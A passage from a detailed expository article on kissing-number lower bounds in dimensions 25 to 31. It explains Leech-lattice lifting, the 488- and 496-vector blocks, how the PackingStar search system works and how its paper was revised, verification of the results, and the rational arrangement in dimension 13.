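Dimension 32 has 240 directions available, but lifting gave only 266,544 spheres there in 2011, when the record was already 276,032. The method therefore produced records only up to dimension 31, and those were still far from the known upper bounds. Cohn and colleagues estimated that the ratio between the upper and lower bounds grew by a factor of about 1.4 with each extra dimension, which makes it about ten in dimension 31.

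### Finding blocks that do not overlap

Dimension 31 needs 51 blocks with no vector in common. The Leech lattice is highly symmetric, so one good block yields many others. Every symmetry preserves cosines and therefore maps a block to another block of the same size.

A randomly chosen symmetry of the Leech lattice is equally likely to send a given shortest vector to any of the 196,560 shortest vectors. The image of a 480-vector block therefore shares, on average, 480 × 480/196,560 vectors with the original, or about 1.17. At least one image shares no more than this average. Both blocks are antipodal, so they share an even number of vectors, and an even number no larger than 1.17 must be 0. That image therefore has no vectors in common with the original.

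The same argument supplies further blocks, but each new block has to drop the vectors it shares with earlier ones, and this overlap grows as more vectors are used. The guaranteed size falls from 480 for the first two blocks to 426 for the 51st. The losses add up in the higher dimensions. In dimension 31, the guaranteed sizes gave 230,872 spheres, whereas 51 full blocks would have given 232,560. Its authors considered the argument convenient and surely not optimal.

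### The 488-vector blocks

Cohn suggested that Kenz Kallal, Tomoka Kan and Eric Wang try to improve these bounds, and they worked on the problem in 2015 at PROMYS, a summer mathematics programme for secondary-school students. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016), they improved the blocks and left the multipliers unchanged. The SIAM Journal on Discrete Mathematics published the paper in 2017.

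They found their antipodal block of 488 vectors by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the result worse, which helps it escape dead ends. It accepts such changes less and less often as the search goes on.

They also sharpened the averaging argument by using the fact that overlaps between antipodal blocks are always even. This often let them guarantee two new blocks at a time, with a combined size at least as large as the old argument gave. The improvement was small, 16 spheres in dimension 31.

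The last step was to construct the blocks explicitly instead of relying on guaranteed sizes. A greedy search, which adds one block at a time and never revisits earlier choices, found 24 disjoint blocks with the full 488 vectors each. The averaging argument guarantees only 462 vectors for the 24th block.

In dimension 31 this explicit search mattered more than the larger block:

| Step | Bound in dimension 31 | Gain |
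|---|---|---|
| 480-vector block, 2011 argument | 230,872 | |
| 488-vector block, 2011 argument | 231,412 | 540 |
| 488-vector block, sharper argument | 231,428 | 16 |
| 488-vector block, explicit disjoint blocks | 232,874 | 1,446 |

Nearly three quarters of the 2,002 additional spheres came from the last step.

The seven bounds that resulted were the records until PackingStar:

| Dimension | 1982 | 2011 | 2016 | Multiplier |
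|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 196,656 | 197,040 | 197,048 | 1 |
| 26 | 196,848 | 198,480 | 198,512 | 4 |
| 27 | 197,142 | 199,912 | 199,976 | 7 |
| 28 | 197,736 | 204,188 | 204,368 | 16 |
| 29 | 198,506 | 207,930 | 208,272 | 24 |
| 30 | 200,046 | 219,008 | 219,984 | 48 |
| 31 | 202,692 | 230,872 | 232,874 | 75 |

In dimensions 25 to 30, the 2016 bound is 196,560 plus 488 times the multiplier. Dimension 30, for example, uses all 24 full blocks along triangles, which gives 196,560 + 48 × 488 = 219,984. In dimension 31 the same formula would give 233,160, which is 286 too high because there aren't enough full blocks. The 24 triangles use all of them and add 23,424 spheres. The 27 pairs use smaller blocks, which together contain 12,890 vectors, about 477 each. The bound is therefore 196,560 + 23,424 + 12,890 = 232,874.

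Kallal, Kan and Wang were surprised to find 24 full blocks and took this as a hint of deeper structure. They thought a better search might produce a 25th, or even all 51. They also suspected that the best possible block would have symmetries that theirs lacked, and they suggested treating the search as a graph problem. In this graph, an edge joins two Leech vectors whenever their cosine is at most 1/4, so a block is a clique, a set of points in which every two are joined. Finding the largest clique is hard in general, but this graph inherits the symmetries of the Leech lattice. The 496-vector blocks that Ma and colleagues reported in 2025 are larger cliques in the same graph.

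## How PackingStar searched and when its results appeared

Kallal, Kan and Wang had suggested treating blocks as cliques in a graph of Leech vectors. PackingStar also grows a block one vector at a time, but it works on the Gram matrix, so the same procedure can search for arrangements outside the Leech lattice. Two programs alternate. The Filler adds vectors until no more fit, and the Corrector then deletes some to make room for others.

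### Choosing the allowed cosines

In a kissing arrangement a cosine can take any value from −1 to 1/2, which leaves infinitely many rows to try. But large arrangements tend to use only a few different cosines, so Ma and colleagues restrict each game to a short list chosen beforehand.

A preliminary search in ordinary coordinates finds candidate values for the list. It takes n − 1 of the spheres already in place and calculates where a new sphere could touch all of them. There are at most two such positions, which are mirror images of each other. In three dimensions, for example, a ball can touch two neighbouring balls from either side, and the cosine between these two positions is −1/3. The program tries many sequences of placements, favours those that have led to large arrangements, and records the cosines it finds.

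The list of cosines limits which arrangements the game can find. In three dimensions, no two of the twelve vectors with two entries ±1 and one entry 0 have cosine −1/3, but some pairs in another arrangement of twelve balls do. A list without −1/3 would rule that arrangement out.

For dimensions 25 to 31, the game searches for blocks. The allowed cosines are −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4, and every vector must be a shortest vector of the Leech lattice. The definition of a block also permits −1/2, so the search excludes any block that uses this cosine. No such block is antipodal, because a vector with cosine −1/2 to another has cosine 1/2 to that vector's opposite, which is too large.

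### How the Filler adds a vector

The first n vectors must each point in a direction that the earlier ones cannot produce by adding and scaling. These n vectors, called the core in the paper, together span the whole space. A later vector is completely determined by its n cosines with the core, so the Filler chooses only those n numbers. It then checks that they describe a vector of length 1 and calculates that vector's cosines with the other vectors in the arrangement. The vector can join if all of these cosines are permitted.

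This can be done by hand for the coins. Let the core be the coins at 0 and 60 degrees, and let a and b be a new coin's cosines with them. The new vector has length 1 exactly when

a² − ab + b² = 3/4.

If the list is −1, −1/2 and 1/2, there are nine pairs (a, b) to test, and four of them pass:

| a | b | Position of the new coin |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 120° |
| −1 | −1/2 | 180° |
| −1/2 | −1 | 240° |
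| 1/2 | −1/2 | 300° |

Suppose the Filler has added the coin at 120 degrees and now tests the one at 180. The vector at 120 degrees is the second core vector minus the first. Its cosine with the new coin is therefore b − a = −1/2 + 1 = 1/2, which is on the list, so the Filler can add the new coin.

In 24 dimensions, four permitted values give 4²⁴ choices, about 280 trillion. Most do not describe a vector of length 1, but there are still far too many to test one by one. The Leech restriction cuts the candidates to at most 196,560.

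The Filler chooses among the candidates using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried. Each branch's score is roughly the average final size of the games that went through it, plus a bonus if the Filler has rarely visited it. When the Filler opens a new branch, it adds permitted vectors at random until none fits. A single random attempt can get stuck early, so the Filler makes several and keeps the largest result.

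Some cores cannot lead to a large arrangement, whatever the Filler adds later. If the list for the coins also includes 0, the Filler may start with two coins at right angles. It can then reach only four coins, at the corners of a square, while a core at 60 degrees leads to six. The later text of the paper describes a way to recognise bad starts. When a core is complete, the Filler calculates an algebraic label that is the same for any n independent vectors from the same arrangement. Part of the label is the determinant of the core's Gram matrix, ignoring factors that are squares of fractions. The determinant is 1 for the square and 3/4 for the hexagon, and 3/4 counts as 3 because 1/4 is the square of 1/2.

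The Filler keeps an average final size for each label. Once enough games with the same label have ended in small arrangements of similar size, it abandons any new game with that label as soon as the core is complete.

### How the Corrector makes room

An arrangement can have no room for another coin and still hold fewer than the maximum. Even if coins can sit at any angle, four at 0, 100, 200 and 300 degrees leave no room for a fifth. Removing the coins at 100 and 200 degrees makes room for four others, at 60, 120, 180 and 240, for a total of six.

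The Corrector is a neural network that learns which vectors to remove. For each vector outside the core, it uses the vector's cosines with the core to produce a probability of keeping it. The program then randomly keeps or removes each of these vectors according to its probability, always leaving the core in place, and the Filler refills the arrangement. In the reported runs, the network had 35.5 million adjustable parameters. By design, the order in which the vectors are listed does not affect their probabilities.

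Ma and colleagues describe the game as cooperative because both players share a reward, the final number of vectors, though the detailed algorithm gives it to them in different forms. The Filler's tree records the final size of each game. The Corrector's reward after each round is proportional to the change in size, so deleting ten vectors and refilling with twelve counts as a gain of two. The Corrector is also trained to give similar internal representations to vectors that play similar roles in the arrangement, judged by how often each cosine occurs in their rows.

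The team ran nine tasks with and without the Corrector to test whether it helps. Without it, arrangements grew faster at first but then levelled off at a smaller size. This fits how the game works, since deleting vectors slows growth early on but lets the search escape dead ends later. The result supports deleting and refilling as a strategy, but measuring how much the network's training contributes would require a comparison with a version that deletes vectors at random. The first three versions of the paper did not include the nine-task test.

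### Starting new games from old ones

When a game ends, PackingStar splits the finished matrix by counting how often each cosine occurs in each row and grouping the rows with identical counts. It then repeats this within each group, using only the cosines between the group's own vectors, until no group splits further. Each group can serve as the start of a new game, usually in the number of dimensions the group spans.

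According to Ma and colleagues, PackingStar first collected different blocks of 488 vectors, including a highly symmetric one. Part of this block came from the optimal 288-vector arrangement in dimension 16 for cosines up to 1/4. The block that Cohn and colleagues built from the Nordstrom–Robinson code in 2011 also has 288 vectors. New games that started from the part taken from the optimal arrangement led to blocks of 496.

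### What people supplied

The system learned the Filler's averages and the Corrector's parameters from its own games. People supplied much of the rest, including the dimension, the largest permitted cosine, the starting matrix and any further restriction for each game. The preliminary search suggested lists of cosines, but according to the paper's statement of contributions, Minghao Liu, Chengdong Ma and Théo Tao discovered the pattern in the cosines through numerical simulation.

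In dimensions 25 to 31, people also supplied the Leech lattice and the lifting construction. The game built blocks of a few hundred vectors, which lifting turned into kissing arrangements. It therefore did not have to build the Gram matrix of a whole arrangement, which would have 197,056 rows in dimension 25. The statement of contributions also credits Zihao Mao with practical insights into the construction in dimension 31, where the bound rose most.

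An early version of the paper concluded that PackingStar had trained "from scratch without any human-designed priors". That might be true of the initial state of the Corrector's network, but it is not true of the search as a whole, because the same version says that a game can start from known geometric structures and that people can add constraints on the candidates. The September 2026 version instead describes the work as an example of collaboration between people and AI.

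### How the paper changed

The first preprint appeared in November 2025. A revised version followed in February 2026, around the time of the press announcement, and further versions appeared on 2 June and 22 September. The title stayed the same, but the list of results grew. Besides the bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, the team reported more and more records for wider spacing, where the largest permitted cosine is below 1/2:

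| Source | Dimensions with records for wider spacing |
|---|---|
| Early version of the paper | 12, 14, 17 |
| February 2026 announcement | 12, 14, 17, 20, 21 |
| September 2026 version | 12, 14, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22 |

The September abstract counts 15 improved bounds: the seven in dimensions 25 to 31, the seven in the last row of the table, and the record among rational arrangements in dimension 13. It says all 15 previous bounds had "held for decades", but those in dimensions 25 to 31 dated only from 2016. The same version adds an arrangement in dimension 78, where there was no earlier record to compare it with. The authors attribute this arrangement to human analysis of PackingStar's data.

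The early version listed the lack of optimality proofs as a limitation of PackingStar. The September version includes such proofs for several of the arrangements with wider spacing. The proofs use Delsarte's method and its extensions, not the game, and they apply only to arrangements that use a prescribed list of cosines, so a larger arrangement with other cosines could still exist.

Some of the credits changed too. In the early version, the team thanked Henry Cohn for helping to identify the new structures and for suggestions that "greatly facilitated" the work on wider spacing. In the September version, they thanked him for discussions, comments and suggestions, but did not mention help with identifying the structures. The early version credited Yuan Qi and Yuan Cheng, who are affiliated with the Shanghai academy and Fudan University, with providing computing resources and making the computation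 more efficient. The September version adds that they led the team that engineered the system.

The biggest change was in how the authors explained the work's importance. In the early version, the key idea was to turn the kissing problem into a game on a matrix. By September they presented the game as a way to explore "extremal configuration spaces". To define such a space, they fix a dimension, a list of cosines and a number of vectors. The space contains every arrangement of that many vectors in which the cosine between any two is on the list and no other vector can be added without breaking this rule. Arrangements that differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a renumbering count as one.

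An arrangement is "extremal" here if it is full, even if it is not the largest possible or a record. With the list −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2, the four coins at the corners of a square and the six coins of the hexagon are both extremal arrangements. The team reports more than 8,000 extremal arrangements across all dimensions, including over 6,000 of the same size in dimension 14.

The new framing does describe something the search used. The game found many blocks of 488 vectors, and one of them contained the piece that led to 496. A program that stopped at the first block of 488 could have missed that piece. But the game hardly changed. The early version already had a Filler and a Corrector, reused finished matrices, and added vectors using essentially the same equations.

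### The February 2026 announcement

AcademicJobs' *Unveiling the Kissing Number Mystery Through AI Innovation* dates the announcement to 14 February 2026. In a Science and Technology Daily report that the news site Huanqiu also carried, Wang credits PackingStar with records for kissing numbers and generalized kissing numbers in dimensions 12, 13, 14, 17, 20, 21 and 25 to 31.

PackingStar raised the ordinary kissing number bound in only seven of the thirteen dimensions on that list, 25 to 31. The results in dimensions 12, 14, 17, 20 and 21 concern wider spacing. In dimension 13 the new arrangement has 1,146 vectors, eight fewer than the 1999 record. AcademicJobs mentions "a significant advancement in dimension 13" alongside the new lower bounds, so a reader could easily mistake that result for a new lower bound.

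Wang also writes that progress across so many dimensions is extremely rare in the problem's three-hundred-year history. The range is unusual with the generalized records included, but less so for ordinary kissing numbers alone, because the bounds in dimensions 25 to 31 had already risen together three times.

The article contrasts PackingStar with AlphaEvolve, which it says improved the bound only in dimension 11 and used a method that is hard to apply more widely. The remark about the method is odd, because PackingStar is the more specialised system. Ma and colleagues themselves describe AlphaEvolve as a general-purpose search, and people have used it on many problems besides kissing numbers.

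In the February press report, Wang highlighted asymmetric arrangements that matched existing records, as evidence that PackingStar had moved beyond traditional symmetric constructions. The September paper instead emphasised the most symmetric arrangements, because these had proved the best starting points for new records. The press report also described people as setting the boundaries of the research while the AI searched at high speed. That description was closer to the paper's methods than the early conclusion had been.

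### Independent checks and databases

The team writes in the September version that all results "have been independently validated and are included in standard databases", without naming the validators or the databases in that sentence. But it has published the arrangements and verification code, so anyone can check the cosines without relying on the training or the search.

Cohn's record table is the standard database for kissing numbers. It does not cover the rational arrangement in dimension 13, which is not the largest known there, or the one in dimension 78, which is beyond the table's range. "All results" can therefore be true only if other databases include these two. The seven bounds in dimensions 25 to 31 qualified for the table when they appeared, but other researchers beat them later in 2026, so the current table cannot show whether they were ever in it.

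## The new bounds in dimensions 25 to 31

PackingStar's seven bounds replaced those that Kallal, Kan and Wang had set in 2016:

| Dimension | Previous lower bound | PackingStar's lower bound | Gain | Gain in per cent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 0.004 | 265,006 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 0.02 | 367,775 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 0.03 | 522,212 |
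| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 0.07 | 752,292 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 0.59 | 1,075,991 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 0.21 | 1,537,707 |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 | 2.35 | – |

The upper bounds come from Cohn's record table, as reported in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (Bockhaus and Glazyrin, 2026), whose comparison ends at dimension 30. Bockhaus and Glazyrin list each upper bound at twice its value because they study packings of balls of different sizes, where the average number of contacts per ball is at most 2K(n). This limit follows from counting each contact from its smaller ball, since a ball can touch at most K(n) balls at least as large as itself.

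All the gains are small compared with the upper bounds. In dimension 25, the upper bound is 34 percent above PackingStar's lower bound, and in dimension 30 it is seven times as large. Of the six dimensions with an upper bound in the table, progress was greatest in dimension 29, where the 1,224 new spheres closed about 0.14 percent of the gap between the bounds.

All seven arrangements use the lifting construction of 2011, so each total has the form

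196,560 + block size × multiplier + auxiliary spheres.

All three quantities that people can vary went up. The blocks grew from 488 vectors to 496. The multiplier rose from 24 to 26 in dimension 29 and from 75 to 84 in dimension 31. Every dimension from 26 upwards also gained auxiliary spheres, which the earlier records had left out. The gains divide as follows:

| Dimension | From larger blocks | From a higher multiplier | From auxiliary spheres | Total gain |
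|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| 28 | 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 192 | 992 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
| 31 | 886 | 4,464 | 126 | 5,476 |

The multipliers changed in only two of the seven dimensions, but they account for 5,456 of the 7,422 additional spheres. In the other five dimensions, most of the gain comes from the larger block.

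### The block of 496 vectors

Ma and colleagues describe the earlier 488-vector blocks as having no apparent geometric structure. Their own block divides into 28 sets of 16 vectors and one set of 48. Each set consists of mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites, so a set of 16 has eight perpendicular directions and the set of 48 has 24, the maximum possible in the space.

The 24 whole-number coordinates of the Leech lattice can be numbered 0 to 23 and paired 0 with 12, 1 with 13, and so on up to 11 with 23. The set of 48 consists of the vectors with ±4 in both coordinates of a pair and zeros elsewhere. This is the simple block that gives only 196,608 spheres in dimension 25, and PackingStar's block adds 448 vectors to it.

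The 448 vectors come in pieces of 128, 128 and 192. If we cut the 24 places into three groups of eight (0 to 7, 8 to 15 and 16 to 23), each piece has zeros throughout one of the groups. From this we can work out what the vectors look like:

- They cannot come from the Leech family with one entry ±3, because those vectors have no zeros.
- They cannot have two entries ±4 either. If the two entries sat on one of the 12 pairs, the vector would already be among the 48. If they did not, some vector among the 48 would share exactly one of its places, with the same sign there. The inner product would be 16, and a block allows at most 8.
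- They must therefore have eight entries ±2.
- The eight places can never include both members of a pair. If they did, one of the four vectors on that pair would match both signs, and the inner product would be 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 16.

With at most one place in common, the inner product is at most 8, which corresponds to a cosine of 1/4, the largest allowed. The 448 vectors therefore fit around the 48.

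A similar count explains the number 16. If two vectors of the block have nonzero entries in the same eight places, their signs differ in an even number d of those places, because each vector has an even number of minus signs. Their inner product is 32 − 8d, which is at most 8 only if d is at least 4. At most 16 sign patterns on eight places can differ pairwise in at least four places, and a full set of 16 consists of eight mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites.

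The piece of 192 vectors is two thirds of a 288-vector arrangement in dimension 16, of the same type as the one that led the search to 496. The 192 vectors lie in a 16-dimensional space, and adding the Leech vectors in that space that are compatible with them completes the arrangement. By contrast, each of the two pieces of 128 vectors can grow to at most 160 within its own 16-dimensional space.

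Kallal, Kan and Wang had suspected that the best block would have symmetries that theirs lacked, and the new block does have some. There are 64 ways of reversing signs that map the block to itself, counting the one that reverses nothing, but only eight of them also map the whole Leech arrangement to itself. The other 56 are symmetries of the block alone, so a search that used only the symmetries of the Leech lattice would not have included them.

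The published data contain six different blocks of 496. Ma and colleagues tell them apart by which pairs of vectors have cosine 1/4. They have not classified all blocks of this size, so there may be more.

### Dimensions 25 to 28

The number of blocks and the number of directions determine how many spheres of each kind an arrangement has. Each block removes 496 vectors from the Leech layer, and each direction adds 496 tilted copies.

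| Dimension | Blocks | Left in the Leech layer | Lifted | Auxiliary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 196,064 | 992 | 0 | 197,056 |
| 26 | 2 | 195,568 | 2,976 | 6 | 198,550 |
| 27 | 5 | 194,080 | 5,952 | 12 | 200,044 |
| 28 | 8 | 192,592 | 11,904 | 24 | 204,520 |
| 29 | 14 | 189,616 | 19,840 | 40 | 209,496 |
| 30 | 24 | 184,656 | 35,712 | 72 | 220,440 |
| 31 | 42 | 175,728 | 62,496 | 126 | 238,350 |

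In dimension 25 the multiplier is 1 and no auxiliary spheres fit, so the bound is 196,560 + 496 = 197,056. The gain of 8 over the previous bound comes entirely from the larger block.

The cosines of this arrangement follow from those of the block. Two different vectors in the block have cosine −1, −1/4, 0 or 1/4. If their copies lie on the same side of the Leech layer, lifting changes these values to −1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the copies lie on opposite sides, the values become −1, −1/2, −1/3 and −1/6, and the two copies of the same vector have cosine 1/3. A lifted and an unlifted vector have cosine 0, ±√6/12 or ±√6/6, so the arrangement is not rational, even though the block is. Together with the cosines of the Leech layer, these values exactly match the list that Ma and colleagues publish for dimension 25.

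In dimension 26 the multiplier is 4, and the total is 196,560 + 4 × 496 + 6 = 198,550. The larger blocks contribute 4 × 8 = 32 of the gain, and the auxiliary spheres contribute the other 6.

In each dimension from 26 to 31, the auxiliary spheres form a second copy of the arrangement of directions, rotated so that it stays at least 30 degrees away from the first. There are therefore 6, 12, 24, 40, 72 and 126 of them, the best known kissing numbers in dimensions two to seven. Auxiliary spheres must form a kissing arrangement among themselves, so there can be at most K(2) = 6 of them in dimension 26, K(3) = 12 in dimension 27 and K(4) = 24 in dimension 28. PackingStar's arrangements reach the maximum in all three dimensions.

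For dimension 27, Yang and colleagues give a rotation that works. Each of the 12 directions has two entries ±1 and one entry 0, and a copy of them is turned by 45 degrees in the first two coordinates. For example, this sends (1, 0, 1) to (1/√2, 1/√2, 1). The inner product of these two vectors is 1 + 1/√2, and dividing by the squared length 2 gives a cosine of about 0.854. No other pair is closer, so the two copies are at least 31.4 degrees apart. The total is 196,560 + 7 × 496 + 12 = 200,044. Of the gain of 68, 7 × 8 = 56 comes from the blocks and 12 from the auxiliary spheres.

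PackingStar's arrangement in dimension 27 keeps the old multiplier of 7. Dividing the directions into four triangles would have used one fewer block and raised the bound to 200,540. This is the only one of the seven dimensions where a better grouping of the directions was still possible.

Dimension 28 has 24 directions in eight triangles, for a multiplier of 16 and a total of 196,560 + 16 × 496 + 24 = 204,520. The blocks add 16 × 8 = 128 spheres. The 24 auxiliary spheres fit easily. If the directions are the four-coordinate vectors with two entries ±1 and the other two 0, the auxiliary vectors can be the eight with a single nonzero entry ±1 and the sixteen with all four entries ±1/2. Each direction is then at least 45 degrees from each auxiliary vector (cosine at most 1/√2).

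### Dimension 29

Here all three sources contribute. The bound is 196,560 + 26 × 496 + 40 = 209,496, and the gain is

24 × 8 + 2 × 496 + 40 = 192 + 992 + 40 = 1,224.

The first term is the old multiplier, 24, times the eight extra vectors per block. The second is the two additional blocks' worth of spheres from the new multiplier, and the third is the number of auxiliary spheres. If the two additional blocks are counted at the old size of 488 instead, the terms become 208, 976 and 40, and the multiplier still accounts for about four fifths of the gain.

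Each block counts for one less than its number of directions, so the multiplier is the total number of directions minus the number of blocks. The old division of the 40 directions used 16 blocks, which gives 40 − 16 = 24. PackingStar's division uses 14 blocks (12 triangles and two pairs), which gives 40 − 14 = 26.

Such a division can be written down by hand. Let the directions be the 40 vectors with two entries ±1 and three entries 0, and start with these four triangles:

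| First corner | Second corner | Third corner |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0, −1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0, 0, −1) |
| (−1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) |

The corners in each row add up to zero, and any two of them have inner product −1, which is a cosine of −1/2. Cyclically shifting the first three coordinates by one place, and then by two, gives eight more triangles. Together, the 12 triangles use every direction once except the four with zeros in the first three places. Those four, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) and their opposites, form the two pairs.

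Ma and colleagues call 12 triangles optimal, which is correct for their 40 directions. The 40 directions add up to zero, because the corners of each triangle do and so do the two members of each opposite pair. Thirteen triangles would use 39 directions, so the remaining one would have to be the zero vector, which is impossible. A thirteenth triangle would not have helped anyway, because no block can use more than three directions. The 40 directions therefore need at least 14 blocks, and the multiplier cannot exceed 26.

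### Dimension 30

The 72 directions were already split into 24 triangles in 2011, so the multiplier of 48 could not increase. PackingStar's total is 196,560 + 48 × 496 + 72 = 220,440. Of the 456 additional spheres, 48 × 8 = 384 come from the blocks and 72 are auxiliary.

The gain is smaller than in dimension 29 only because the grouping of directions had no room for improvement. The larger block adds twice as many spheres here as in dimension 29. As in dimension 26, the auxiliary spheres only just fit. Takhanov and Yun give the largest cosine between an auxiliary sphere and a direction as exactly √3/2, the cosine of 30 degrees.

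### Dimension 31

The largest gain came from regrouping 126 directions in seven dimensions. The old division into triangles and pairs used 51 blocks, which gave a multiplier of 126 − 51 = 75. PackingStar divided all 126 directions into 42 triangles. This raises the multiplier to 126 − 42 = 84, the highest possible with 126 directions, and brings the total to 196,560 + 84 × 496 + 126 = 238,350.

The 126 directions cannot be divided into 21 hexagons, so the 42 triangles cannot be found by splitting each of 21 hexagons into two triangles. The directions form 63 opposite pairs, or axes, and a hexagon uses three of them. Ma and colleagues label the axes with the 63 six-digit binary strings other than 000000 and mark the 28 axes whose label x makes x₁x₄ + x₂x₅ + x₃x₆ odd. With a suitable labelling, every hexagon contains one or three marked axes. If 21 hexagons used each axis once, the number of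 marked axes would be a sum of 21 odd numbers, which is odd, but 28 is even.

The best division using hexagons has 20 of them plus three mutually perpendicular axes. This gives 40 triangles and three pairs, with a multiplier of 83 and a total of 237,854 spheres. PackingStar's division gains one more block of spheres by avoiding hexagons. In the example that Ma and colleagues published, no triangle appears together with its opposite, so the two ends of every axis belong to triangles in different planes. They have no geometric explanation for why such a division exists.

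The gain in this dimension is harder to split than the others because the 2016 record used smaller blocks along its 27 pairs, with 12,890 vectors in all. With 496 vectors in every block, the old multiplier of 75 would have given 233,760 spheres, 886 more than the 2016 bound. The eight extra vectors per block account for 75 × 8 = 600 of these, and replacing the undersized blocks with full-sized ones accounts for the other 286. Raising the multiplier by 9 adds 9 × 496 = 4,464 spheres, and the auxiliary spheres add 126, for a total gain of 5,476.

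The new grouping also made it easier to supply full blocks, since it needs 42 disjoint blocks and the old one needed 51. PackingStar's arrangement has more spheres than the 2016 arrangement, although it removes fewer vectors from the Leech layer (20,832 instead of 24,602).

Most of this gain did not depend on the 496-vector block. Suppose Kallal, Kan and Wang had known the 42 triangles in 2016. They could have used their 24 full blocks, with 11,712 vectors, and the largest 18 of their other 27. Those 18 held at least two thirds of the 12,890 vectors, or 8,594. Lifting all 42 blocks along triangles would have given at least

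196,560 + 2 × (11,712 + 8,594) = 237,172

spheres. At least 4,298 of the 5,476 additional spheres therefore follow from the regrouping alone, which is a puzzle about 126 vectors in seven dimensions and has nothing to do with the Leech lattice.

### Checking the blocks

Most of the work in verifying these bounds is checking the blocks. There are at most 126 directions and as many auxiliary spheres, so those are quick to check.

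In September 2026, Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University checked five of PackingStar's blocks that they wanted to use in their own constructions. They used two separately written programs and worked entirely in whole numbers. They confirmed that each block has 496 different vectors, all from the three Leech families and all with squared length 32. The largest inner product among the 496 × 495/2 = 122,760 pairs in each block was 8, which is a cosine of exactly 1/4. Four of the blocks together contain 1,984 different vectors, or 4 × 496, so no two of those four overlap.

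One block is enough to prove the bound in dimension 25, and two disjoint blocks are enough in dimension 26. Lifting the four disjoint blocks along four triangles gives more than PackingStar's 200,044 spheres, which proves the bound in dimension 27. Dimensions 28 to 31 need between 8 and 42 disjoint blocks, so five are not enough.

Work by Takhanov and Yun also supports the bounds in these dimensions, which Ma and colleagues checked with their own program. Takhanov and Yun started from PackingStar's arrangements in all seven dimensions and looked for room for more spheres. In each dimension, they verified a complete arrangement at least as large as PackingStar's, after rotating the lifted and auxiliary spheres slightly relative to the rest.

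### What the authors thought might be optimal

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues went beyond the seven lower bounds and conjectured that the 496-vector block may be the largest possible. They added that the 25-dimensional arrangement built from it "could also attain the maximum kissing number", but acknowledged that they had no proof. They also wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" their way of assembling the blocks is optimal within this type of construction.

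For the block, they relied on its clear geometric structure and on the way the search converged. Neither is strong evidence. Leech's slices in dimensions 17 to 21 also had a very clear structure, and they remained the best known for 57 years until Cohn and Li beat them. As for convergence, PackingStar's search had found several different blocks of 488 vectors before it found one of 496. The search also never tried blocks containing the cosine −1/2, which the lifting construction permits. The only proven limit, from 2011, allows a block of up to 850 vectors.

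Proving the conjecture about dimension 25 would have required much more than proving the conjecture about the block. Even if no block has more than 496 vectors, a larger arrangement could use a different lifting height, several blocks at once, or no lifting at all. Takhanov and Yun refuted the dimension 25 conjecture in September 2026 with an arrangement of 197,058 spheres that uses the same block.

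The claim about assembly is partly right. The multipliers are the highest possible for the given directions in every dimension except 27. By September 2026, the authors had removed all three conjectures from the paper's account of dimensions 25 to 31.

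## Dimension 13 and the arrangements with wider angles between spheres

Ma and colleagues count 15 improved bounds in the September 2026 version of their paper, eight of them outside dimensions 25 to 31. One of the eight is the record among rational arrangements in dimension 13, and the other seven are lower bounds for generalized kissing numbers, where the spheres must be further apart.

### A record among rational arrangements

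PackingStar's arrangement in dimension 13 has 1,146 spheres. The best earlier arrangement with only rational cosines was Leech and Sloane's from 1971, with 1,130. Zinoviev and Ericson's arrangement from 1999 has 1,154, so the lower bound for K(13) did not change.

Twelve balls around a thirteenth in ordinary space show how Zinoviev and Ericson's slight shift of some of the 1,130 spheres could open gaps. Take the twelve vectors

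(±1, ±t, 0), (0, ±1, ±t), (±t, 0, ±1),

scaled to length 1. At t = 1 they are the vectors with two entries ±1 and one entry 0, and each outer ball touches four others. As t grows from 1 to the golden ratio, about 1.618, no two balls ever overlap. At the end they sit at the corners of an icosahedron, where neighbours are 63.4 degrees apart and no two outer balls touch. In three dimensions the room gained is not enough for another ball, but in dimension 13 a similar adjustment makes room for 24.

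Apart from −1 and the cosine of a vector with itself, the cosines in this family are ±t/(t² + 1) and ±(t² − 1)/(t² + 1). When t is the golden ratio, they are all ±1/√5, which is irrational. When t = 8/5, they are ±40/89 and ±39/89, which are rational, and the outer spheres still don't touch. So when the spheres have room to move, a small shift can make the cosines rational. Irrational cosines are an obstacle only where contacts lock the spheres in place. The definition doesn't rule out a rational arrangement of 1,154 or more spheres.

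Rational cosines make exact checking easier. The cosines among the 1,146 vectors are −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, so multiplying the Gram matrix by 4 turns every entry into a whole number. A computer can then confirm without rounding that the matrix is positive semidefinite and has rank 13. Rational cosines are convenient but not necessary for exact proofs, since the arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31 have irrational cosines and short exact proofs. Ma and colleagues also expect rational arrangements to help with encoding and decoding in communications, but they give no example.

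PackingStar restricted its search in dimension 13 to either the six cosines above or those six and −3/4, so it could not have found Zinoviev and Ericson's arrangement.

### How the 1,146 vectors fit together

Ma and colleagues later worked out how the arrangement is built. It splits the 13 coordinates into groups of six and seven and starts from the best known kissing arrangements in those dimensions, which have 72 and 126 vectors.

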